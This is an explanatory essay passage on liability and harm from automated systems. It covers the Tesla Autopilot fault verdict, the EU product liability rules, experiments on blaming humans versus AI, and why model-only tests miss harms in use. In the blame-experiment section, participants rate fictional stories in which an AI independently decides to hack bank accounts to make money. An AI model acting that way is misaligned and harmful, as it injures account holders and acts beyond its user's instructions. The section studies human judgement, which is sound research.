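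McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at his speed. Both sides agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alert or brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds and about 150 feet before the impact. About a minute earlier, a dashboard message had warned McGee that cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. The parties disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had also disabled the separate emergency braking system.

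In three months of owning the car, McGee had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut itself off for the rest of the drive because he had ignored its warnings. He often got around this by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On his last trip he had already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from a second. This record counts against both McGee and Tesla, which had the data and let him restart the system within moments.

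### Three missing features and a misleading name

The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective because it lacked three features.

| Missing feature | The plaintiffs' argument | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on where Autopilot works | The manual restricted steering assistance to highways and limited-access roads, but the software allowed it on Card Sound Road. Cadillac's system already had such a limit. | The driver decides where to use the system, and McGee could have sped and looked for his phone without it. |
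| Better monitoring of the driver | The system let drivers stop paying attention. | McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, and nobody knows whether a camera would have made him look up. |
| Alerts and braking for objects outside the lane | The car detected the obstacles early enough for it or McGee to act. | No car sold in 2019 could have avoided this crash, and such a feature would make cars brake for hazards that aren't there. |

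The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately and had encouraged them to expect too much of Autopilot. In 2016 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the car's radar would detect anything large or dense and start braking. A US safety regulator later concluded that the name "Autopilot" encourages drivers to trust the system too much. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself.

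The link between this marketing and the crash is weak. There was no evidence that McGee had heard Musk's statements, and he said they hadn't affected his decision to buy the car. He had probably watched online videos about its features, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel. He testified that he knew the car was not self-driving but believed it would stop for a parked car.

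Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and one of the plaintiffs' experts, thought that Autopilot had made McGee complacent, which would be an indirect effect of the system. But she conceded that she had no study showing that Autopilot users reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers, and that it would be speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone without Autopilot. The argument about alerts and braking is about what the car could have done once he looked down, whatever his reason, and engineers can at least test that.

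### McGee as an intervening cause

Tesla's main defence was that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. An intervening cause, meaning an act that comes between a defendant's conduct and the harm, can relieve the defendant of liability, but usually not if the defendant should have foreseen it. The plaintiffs argued that McGee's carelessness could clear Tesla only if it was "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre". It is hard to describe his carelessness that way, because the car had already locked him out of Autopilot 23 times.

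In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom let the claims of defective design and failure to warn go to trial, but dismissed those of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that, in her view, McGee's admitted negligence did not by itself make him solely responsible, especially since he had testified that he was counting on Autopilot to prevent a crash. She found enough evidence that defects in Autopilot were a "substantial factor" in the injuries, a test that several causes can meet. Like the Osorio ruling on face recognition, this decision only allowed the case to continue.

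Courts use foreseeability to decide which of a harm's many but-for causes should make someone liable, but foreseeability does not affect whether something was a cause. If a timely alert would have made McGee brake, its absence was a but-for cause of the crash, however surprising his behaviour was.

### How 33% became $243 million

The jury first valued the harm without regard to who had caused it. According to Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, it set damages at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. The court then applied Tesla's percentage:

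- Benavides Leon's family: 33% of $59 million = $19.5 million
- Angulo: 33% of $70 million = $23.1 million

Tesla's share of these compensatory damages is therefore about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla's percentage of fault did not reduce the punitive damages, so Tesla's total is $242.6 million.

Dividing damages by percentage of fault is called comparative fault. McGee had settled a separate lawsuit, so he was not a defendant (Fortune, 2025), but the jury could still assign fault to him. Florida uses several liability, which means each wrongdoer pays only its own share. Joint and several liability would let the victims collect everything from either wrongdoer, who could then try to recover the other's share. The choice of rule matters most when one wrongdoer can't pay, and few drivers could pay 67% of $129 million,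 or $86.4 million.

| Rule | Compensatory damages the victims can collect from Tesla | Who loses if McGee can't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $42.6 million | The victims |
| Joint and several liability | Up to $129 million | Tesla |
| McGee is the sole cause | Nothing | The victims |

Comparative fault can be much harsher when the injured person is the careless driver. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers, and that a driver with 67% of the fault would collect nothing in most states. Suppose McGee had suffered $10 million of harm and sued Tesla. With 67% of the fault, he would receive $3.3 million in a state that only reduces damages by the claimant's share of the fault, but nothing in a state that bars recovery by anyone more than half at fault. If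 the jury had put his fault at 49%, he would receive $5.1 million in either state.

### Post-trial motions and the appeal

After the trial, Tesla (2025) asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages, arguing that McGee's fault was "much closer to 100% than 67%". She refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" the verdict, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

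Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber and three other business groups filed in July, argues that manufacturers will abandon new safety features if juries can punish them for not adding more. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

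The fault percentage could also decide the size of the punitive award. Tesla argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages after they are reduced for McGee's fault. That cap would be about $128 million, and the total award would fall to about $170 million. If the cap were based on the unreduced damages, it would be $387 million, and the $200 million punitive award would stand.

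### Why the percentage measures fault

The jury's 33% is Tesla's share of the legal fault. It does not measure how much Autopilot raised the risk of the crash, or what fraction of such crashes a better design would prevent. Nor does it follow from either of two possible accounts of what caused the crash. If McGee's attention alone would have prevented the crash, and a timely alert alone would have too, each failure was a but-for cause of all the harm. If the alert would have come too late, its absence contributed nothing.

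If McGee had fainted with his foot on the accelerator instead of reaching for his phone, the car would have behaved the same way, and automatic braking would have prevented just as much harm. But McGee would have done nothing wrong, so a jury that still found the car defective would probably assign most or all of the fault to Tesla, even though the car's causal contribution was the same.

The two shares also measure different things. McGee's is for carelessness, while the claims against Tesla were for strict liability, which depends on whether the product was defective, not on whether the company was careless. A defect and a lapse of attention have no common measure, like the bricks and mortar in Lewontin's example, so the jury had to use its judgement.

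Shapley shares also add up to 100%, but anyone who calculates them has to state the reference standards and can then show the arithmetic. The jury did not state a standard or show any arithmetic, although the standard was one of the main disputes at the trial. Tesla's expert had tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from 2019. Bloom excluded his daytime tests, in which cars approached a target from behind at 25 mph, but allowed the night-time tests, which resembled the crash more closely. Tesla says that none of the cars could have avoided the collision. If so, the Model S's braking made no difference compared with theirs, but Tesla's decision to allow Autopilot on Card Sound Road may have made a large difference compared with Cadillac's system, which drivers could not switch on outside approved roads.

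We can't tell from the verdict which comparison the jury accepted or which missing features it thought mattered, so an engineer trying to prevent the next crash would learn very little from the number.

Tesla's 33% share of the fault may partly reflect events after the crash. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding data from the car, and Cummings later said on a podcast that she thought the jury awarded punitive damages because of a "cover up". Tesla denies a cover-up and says Bloom found no bad faith. It argues that the accusation also prejudiced the jury on liability. If so, part of the 33% is for conduct that can't have contributed to the crash.

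### The European rule for a third party's fault

If the crash had happened in the European Union with a new enough car, the victims could have claimed all their compensatory damages from Tesla once they established that a defect caused their injuries. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, which has been the EU rule since 1985. National law determines whether the manufacturer can recover part of the money from the third party. A court can still reduce or refuse damages if the injured person was at fault. McGee's 67% share of the fault would therefore count against his own claim if he sued, but not against Angulo's.

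The bigger change is that the directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability the product has to learn after the sale. A manufacturer usually escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from an update under its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

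Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
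- If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. In a case like Benavides, the victims could argue that a collision with a parked car is typical of a system that fails to warn of parked cars. Tesla would then have to show that McGee would not have reacted in time. It would be no clearer what he would have done, but the uncertainty would count against Tesla instead of the victims.

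The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, so many of the harms in earlier cases would fall outside it. A patient injured because of a defective sepsis alert could have a claim, but a false fraud penalty would not be enough by itself to support one, because the directive does not cover pure economic loss or discrimination.

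### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. When ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to take control in a confusing situation, and they stalled the aircraft.

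The claim is that people blame the nearest human more than the machine, and that this is a mistake because the human had little control. Experiments with invented stories can test the first part. Carro and Lagnado ran five such experiments with British and American participants, using stories in which a person and an AI both contributed to bank accounts being hacked. Participants rated each party's causal role and blame from 0 to 100.

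In the first study, a user told an AI to make money and the AI decided to hack the accounts. The 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and the user's at 45, which is the opposite of what a crumple zone would produce. In the second study, the results were similar when the AI also chose its own goal. But when the user told it to hack the accounts, the user's blame was rated 87 and the AI's 47.

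The third study swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. Comparing it with the second study shows how much blame a human and an AI each received for doing the same thing.

| What the party did | Average blame if human | Average blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack the accounts | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the accounts as instructed | 87 | 47 |
| Told the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
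| Decided to hack the accounts to make money | 94 | 74 |

The human received 20 to 40 points more blame in every role. This supports part of Elish's claim, since people seem to judge humans more harshly. But closeness to the harm was not what mattered most, because a user who ordered the hacking got far more blame than the AI that carried it out.

In the fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the scenario, which had either ignored worrying safety tests or failed to run them. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the outcome. They held the user less responsible than in the version without a developer, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. When the AI had chosen to hack the accounts, this change alone reduced the user's average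 blame from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. How much people blame the nearest human therefore depends partly on how many other parties the story mentions.

Participants also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution, and these but-for judgements differed from their ratings of cause and blame. When the user ordered the hacking, participants thought the losses about equally unlikely without the user (24 out of 100) and without the AI (22), but they rated the user 20 points higher as a cause and 39 points higher for blame. If jurors think the same way, the percentages of fault they assign will follow intention and control more closely than causal effect.

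*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found less support for the crumple zone. In three studies with 628 participants, a human and a machine each acted autonomously in stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. In the first two studies, participants blamed whoever broke a norm more than whoever followed one, and the size of this effect did not differ between humans and machines. In the third, the more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, whichever of them was human.

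The two sets of results may disagree because they come from different kinds of story. Carro and Lagnado described a deliberate crime, and people may doubt that an AI can intend one in the way a person can. Meier and colleagues described two independent agents, so neither was supposed to supervise the other. Carro and Lagnado also cite other experiments in which people blamed automated vehicles more than the humans involved.

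None of these experiments tests Elish's central case, a supervisor who gets control of a failing system too late to do much about it. Researchers could keep the machine's failure the same and vary how long the supervisor has to react, from ten seconds down to one. If blame stayed high as the time shrank, people would be ignoring how little the supervisor could do.

McGee had about 11 seconds and was pressing the accelerator himself, so the 67% of fault the jury assigned to him is not a clear example of a moral crumple zone. Cummings said on the podcast that Tesla had avoided responsibility until then because "the driver was the scapegoat". That may describe some earlier cases, but in this one the jury heard weeks of evidence about the company. The pattern Meier and colleagues found would help explain why Tesla spent so much of its defence on McGee's recklessness, since the jury would probably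 have blamed Tesla less if it had blamed him more.

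## What tests of a model alone leave out

Courts and investigators start from a harm that has already happened, but a hospital or police force choosing software has to predict harm. Its first evidence is usually a test of the model alone, in which developers or outside examiners give the model cases with known answers and count its mistakes. Nobody acts on the outputs during the test, so they can't harm anyone.

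### From error rates to harm

For a classifier, a model-only test mainly measures two things: the false positive rate *f*, and the share of true cases that the model catches, *d*. Predicting harm takes several more quantities. If *N* people are screened, the expected harm is roughly:

*H* = *N*[(1 − *b*)*fcs* + *b*(1 − *ad*)*m*]

The first part of the formula is the harm from false flags, and the second is the harm from missed cases.

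| Symbol | Meaning | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| *f*, *d* | False positive rate and share of true cases caught | The model and the quality of its inputs |
| *b* | Base rate | Who is screened |
| *c* | Share of false flags that people act on | The human response |
| *a* | Share of right flags that people act on | The human response |
| *s* | Harm from acting on a false flag | The institution's rules |
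| *m* | Harm from a missed case | The condition, and what could have been done about it |

The formula assumes that nobody finds a true case without the model's help, and it uses averages for the two kinds of harm. A real institution would have to check both assumptions.

Even *f* and *d* can change after the test, because they depend on the inputs as well as the model. For example, a classifier tested on clean records may be given out-of-date ones once it is deployed.

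In the hypothetical benefits office, 100,000 honest claimants, a false positive rate of 5% and a wrong confirmation rate of 20% produced 1,000 wrongful penalties. If each penalty costs the claimant €384, the total harm is €384,000. If it costs €9,600, as under the Dutch all-or-nothing rule, the total harm is €9.6 million. The classifier's test results would be the same in both cases.

### When a more accurate model does more harm

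Suppose the office buys a better classifier with a lower false positive rate, *f*′, and the caseworkers' rate of wrong confirmation changes to *c*′. If everything else stays the same, the harm from false flags increases when *f*′*c*′ is greater than *fc*. The break-even point is therefore:

*c*′ = *c* × *f* / *f*′

A classifier that halves the false positive rate does more harm if caseworkers become more than twice as likely to confirm a false flag.

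| Classifier | False flags | Caseworkers confirm | Wrongful penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old (5%) | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 |
| New (2.5%) | 2,500 | 20% | 500 |
| New (2.5%) | 2,500 | 40% (break-even) | 1,000 |
| New (2.5%) | 2,500 | 50% | 1,250 |

Caseworkers might confirm a larger share of false flags because they trust the new classifier too much, or because its remaining errors are harder to spot. With face recognition at strict settings, the remaining errors were harder to spot, but false positives fell so much that this effect was far too small to cancel out the improvement.

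The damage from careless checking is also limited, because caseworkers can't confirm more than 100% of false flags. A classifier with a false positive rate below *fc* will therefore cause fewer wrongful penalties than the old one even if nobody checks its flags. In this office, *fc* is 1%.

The number of untreated patients can increase in the same way. Suppose a model misses 20 of every 100 patients with an infection, and staff find 10 of those 20 themselves. A better model misses only 12, but staff have stopped looking, so 12 patients go untreated instead of 10.

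More accurate information can also make a person's judgement worse. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical example of a doctor who estimates a patient's risk from up to three tests. She gives the most informative test almost three times the weight it deserves, gives the least informative slightly too much, and weighs the other correctly. The table compares the average squared error of her estimate with that of someone who weighs every test correctly.

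| Tests shown | Error with correct weights | The doctor's error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| The most informative one | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| The other two | 0.09 | 0.0925 |
| All three | 0 | 0.2525 |

An evaluation of the information alone would favor showing all three tests, but this doctor does better with only the two weaker ones. If she learned a test's true weight after using it once, though, showing all three would produce less total error by the third patient. A short trial with real users can therefore be misleading too.

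### NIST's face recognition tests

The best-known model-only tests of face recognition come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST intends the tests to help government and police decide where and how to use the technology. Companies submit algorithms, and NIST runs them on photographs that it doesn't release.

In August 2026, the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in most of the latest one-to-many tests, including a search of mugshots of 12 million people. It also reported over 40% fewer identification errors on visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry. The announcement gives no error rates, so a buyer can't tell whether its error rate fell from 10% to 6% or from 0.1% to 0.06%.

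In an earlier round, one of NEC's algorithms missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The article's figure of 99.85% correct identification applies only to searches for people who are in the database. The share of the algorithm's matches that are correct depends on how often the person searched for is in the database.

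| Per 100,000 searches | Half of the people are in the database | One person in 1,000 is in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Right matches | 49,925 | 100 |
| False matches | 50 | 100 |
| Share of matches that are right | 99.9% | 50% |

The situation in the second column resembles that of a shop that scans every customer for a few known shoplifters. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid did this from 2012 to 2020, and its staff confronted innocent customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* attributes the harm partly to poor photographs, badly trained employees and the decision to use the system mainly in non-white neighbourhoods. A test of the algorithm would not reveal any of these factors.

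Image quality is the other large difference between testing and use. NIST (2019) reported that the best algorithms missed only about 0.1% of people in good portraits. But for at least 5% of images, the scores were too weak to separate right matches from wrong ones, so a person had to decide. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) warned that its low error rates came mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, and that accuracy declines with other images.

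Algorithms have improved a great deal since then. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a set of slides by the NIST scientist Patrick Grother, states that a face search will succeed every time if five conditions hold:

- The algorithm is a recent, leading one.
- The person is in the database.
- The stored photograph is not too old.
- Nobody has manipulated the image.
- The image has only limited quality problems.

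He adds caveats, such as one about twins. Only the first condition is about the algorithm, and a police force has to find out for itself how often the other four hold. Ageing alone can matter a lot. In searches of border photographs taken ten years after the originals, one algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men first photographed as young teenagers.

Poor images can also increase false positives. Grother's slides include a pair of tiny, low-resolution faces of different people that gets a high similarity score. Cuellar and colleagues generally found fewer false positives when they degraded images, but they tested only one open-source algorithm. A police force that searches with blurred stills therefore can't assume that the blur will raise or lower the number of false positives.

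False positive rates can also differ between groups, which a single overall rate doesn't show. Grother shows results for an algorithm with a threshold meant to produce a false match in one search in 500. The rate was about one in 16 for East Asian women and one in 1,300 for Eastern European men. A user's rate would depend on whom it searches for and who is in its database.

The biggest gap is that the NIST ranking doesn't test the person who reviews the faces a police search returns. Investigators often set the software to return a fixed number of faces, whatever their scores. If the culprit isn't in the database, the algorithm then has a false alarm rate of 100%, as Grother puts it, and the system is "algorithm + human". Whether an innocent person becomes a suspect depends entirely on the reviewer.

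### Rotterdam's model, examined from outside

NIST can test a company's algorithm because the company submits it. Outsiders rarely get such access to a welfare model. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, sent requests to governments across Europe, and only Rotterdam handed over its model and source code, after nearly two years. The city refused to release the training data, but it sent charts in a web file whose code accidentally contained real records, without names.

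Rotterdam used the model from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year. The model combined 500 decision trees and drew on 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Staff had trained it on past investigations, and "fraud" included unintentional rule-breaking.

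To test whether gender itself raised a person's score, the journalists made two copies of the training data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and scored both. Since nothing else differed, any change in a person's score came from gender. They tested other inputs the same way and found that the characteristics that raised the score included being young, being a woman, being a parent and speaking poor Dutch.

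This is a causal finding, but only about the score. Lighthouse Reports had no figures on the model's accuracy for each group, so it couldn't compare women's higher scores with how often investigators found violations among women. The training data also didn't represent all welfare recipients. A higher score harmed someone only through an investigation, which could range from a check of bank statements to a home visit in which officials counted toothbrushes.

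Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. If random checks would find violations in 20 of every 100 files, the model's choices would find them in 30, and the other 70 people would still be investigated despite having committed no violation. The city's code included a test for whether some groups were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the test. The city said it suspended the model in 2021 after similar internal assessments found bias that it could not remove.

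### Amsterdam's Smart Check

*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes how the city tried to avoid such problems with Smart Check, a model meant to help decide which new welfare applications to investigate. The developers chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, limited it to 15 inputs, and left out gender, nationality and age. When tests showed that an early version wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, the developers reweighted the training data, and the gap largely closed in tests.

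In 2023 the city ran a live pilot for about three months on roughly 1,600 applications. Smart Check was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but it flagged more applicants than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also reversed, so the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. The city abandoned the project that November, after spending about €500,000.

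The difference may have arisen because the training cases came from past investigations, and officials had chosen whom to investigate. A model can appear fair and accurate on those people and still do badly on everyone who applies. With only 1,600 applications, chance could also account for some of the reversal. Even without explaining the failure, the pilot was useful because it let the city compare the model directly with its existing caseworkers before the model had affected many people. The tests on paper could not provide that comparison.

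### Medical questions from the public

With a chatbot, the user affects the model's input as well as responding to its output. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they would normally use. They also gave the descriptions directly to the models.

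| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using a language model did no better than those using their normal sources. A lack of knowledge in the models therefore does not explain the result, at least for naming the condition. Users often left out important details, and some did not adopt correct suggestions from the model.

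Only part of the gap of about 60 percentage points can be attributed to the users. When tested alone, the models received a complete description of the case. Patients don't know which details matter, so a good doctor would ask. When a symptom was missing, the answer might have been right if either the model had asked about it or the user had volunteered it. As in the benefits office, the two causes overlap, and how we divide that overlap depends on how much we expect of each party.

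Much better models have replaced the three in the study, and they may ask better questions. A higher score on complete descriptions would not show whether they do, because the score for naming conditions was already close to 100%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, but the simulations didn't predict the failures of real participants, so a developer who wants to know how people will use a new model has to test it with people.

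### Child protection workers with a risk score

Tests of a model alone can also underestimate how useful it will be. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 participants in American child protection. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, they could consult an algorithm's score from 1 to 20, and did so in at least 73% of decisions.

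The score predicted whether officials would remove a child from home within two years. It used only past child welfare records, which the workers could already see. The workers remained free to ignore the score.

Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of harm that combined several hospital measures also fell by 0.05 standard deviations. The teams investigated more of the children who were being harmed and fewer of those in better health, without investigating more families overall.

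This would have been difficult to predict from the algorithm's accuracy, because the teams did not simply investigate more children with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score changed what they paid attention to. It summarised a family's history, so workers could spend more time on what had changed and whether a visit would help. Another investigation might not make a child with a high score any safer. The gains were concentrated in the more complicated cases.

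Grimon and Mills could not legally or practically run a third group in which the algorithm decided alone, so, as in the analysis of the bail trial, they estimated bounds on what it would have done. They conclude that workers who had the score probably did better than the algorithm alone would have, and that requiring an investigation for every high score would not have helped.

The evidence on equality is weaker. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income fell by about half, but the reduction was not statistically significant, and only 4% of the children were Black. However, workers who had the score investigated low-scoring Black children much less often than workers who didn't, and harm did not detectably increase.

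The participants in the LSAT and face-matching experiments struggled to tell when a model was wrong. Unlike them, the social workers had information that the algorithm lacked, such as the current allegation, and discussed cases with colleagues. Grimon and Mills think both advantages may have been crucial, so an agency whose staff decide alone and in a hurry should not expect the same result.

### Four ways to test a model in use

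An institution can test a model under more realistic conditions in at least four ways. Each supplies different parts of the formula.

| Method | What it can attribute | Cost | Ethical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running: the model scores live cases but nobody sees the output | Errors from the model, with real inputs and the real base rate | Moderate, since it needs a live data connection | Staff receive no warning even when the model is right |
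| Tests with real users on cases with known answers | The effect of outputs on people's decisions | Low to moderate, but experts' time is expensive | Few, though researchers may have to mislead participants |
| Randomised roll-out | The total effect of introducing the model on real outcomes | High, since it often needs thousands of cases | Some people get the worse option, and asking for consent may be impractical |
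| Incident reporting | The sequence of causes in a particular case | Low per report, but thorough investigations are slow | Somebody usually has to be hurt or endangered first |

Silent running, in which staff don't see the model's alerts, comes closest to a model-only test. At the Tufts hospitals, it showed how many false sepsis alerts staff would have received, but not how many they would have ignored. It also prevents the alerts from changing the treatment that later determines whether they count as correct.

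Tests with users measure *a* and *c*, and researchers can vary one thing at a time, such as whether reviewers see a similarity score. But participants know that their mistakes won't send anyone to jail, and they don't have forty other alerts waiting. So these tests are better at showing that a display misleads people than at estimating how often it will do so at work.

A randomised roll-out measures whether people are better off, which is what an institution most wants to know. In its simplest form, as in the kidney alert trial, it doesn't show how much of the result is due to the model and how much to the way people responded to it.

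An institution could separate the effects of the model and the human response by randomising both. The benefits office could assign claims at random to the old or the new classifier, and separately to ordinary or stricter checking. This would produce all four combinations, which we need to calculate the interaction and the Shapley shares. This trial needs far more cases than a simple one, because each combination gets only a quarter of them. The office would also have to investigate a sample of penalties thoroughly to find out which were wrongful.

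Of the four, only incident reports explain why a particular person was harmed. They can reveal a cause that nobody thought to test, such as a phone display that hides a cancelled gun alert. But they rarely include the errors that people caught, so they can't show how often a model or its users fail.

An institution can reduce the risk to the public by using these methods in order: run the model silently, test the display with its own staff, randomise a limited roll-out, and then keep collecting incident reports. Each step gives it a chance to stop before more people are affected, as Amsterdam did. A small charity or school may be unable to afford a trial and would have to rely on one from a similar institution.

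### Why model-only tests are still worth running

Tests of a model alone are still needed. They take little enough time and money to repeat for every new version, while a randomised trial may take years, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time it ends. These tests also allow a fair comparison, because they use the same cases for every model. If two algorithms get different results on the same photographs, the difference must come from the algorithms, whereas a difference between two police forces could come from the software, the pictures or the officers.

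Testing a model alone allows a scale that would be impossible with human reviewers. For its 2019 report on demographic differences, NIST tested nearly 200 face recognition algorithms on more than 18 million images of over 8 million people, and found that accuracy varied between groups for most of them. Researchers could not have learned this from wrongful arrests, because too few cases are known and those cases have too many other possible explanations.

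Model-only tests also locate faults that a developer can fix. When Lighthouse Reports varied only gender and the score changed, it identified an input that Rotterdam could remove or adjust. A citywide increase in wrongful penalties would not have pointed to any particular input.

A bad test result can be enough to reject a model before anyone is exposed to it. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell told Lighthouse Reports that Rotterdam's model was "essentially random guessing". Testing it with caseworkers would not have made its scores good evidence of fraud. A good result can occasionally be enough to show that a model would reduce harm. If the benefits office found that a classifier flagged fewer than 1% of honest claimants in its own live files, it would know that wrongful penalties would fall however carelessly its staff checked the flags, as long as the penalties themselves stayed the same.
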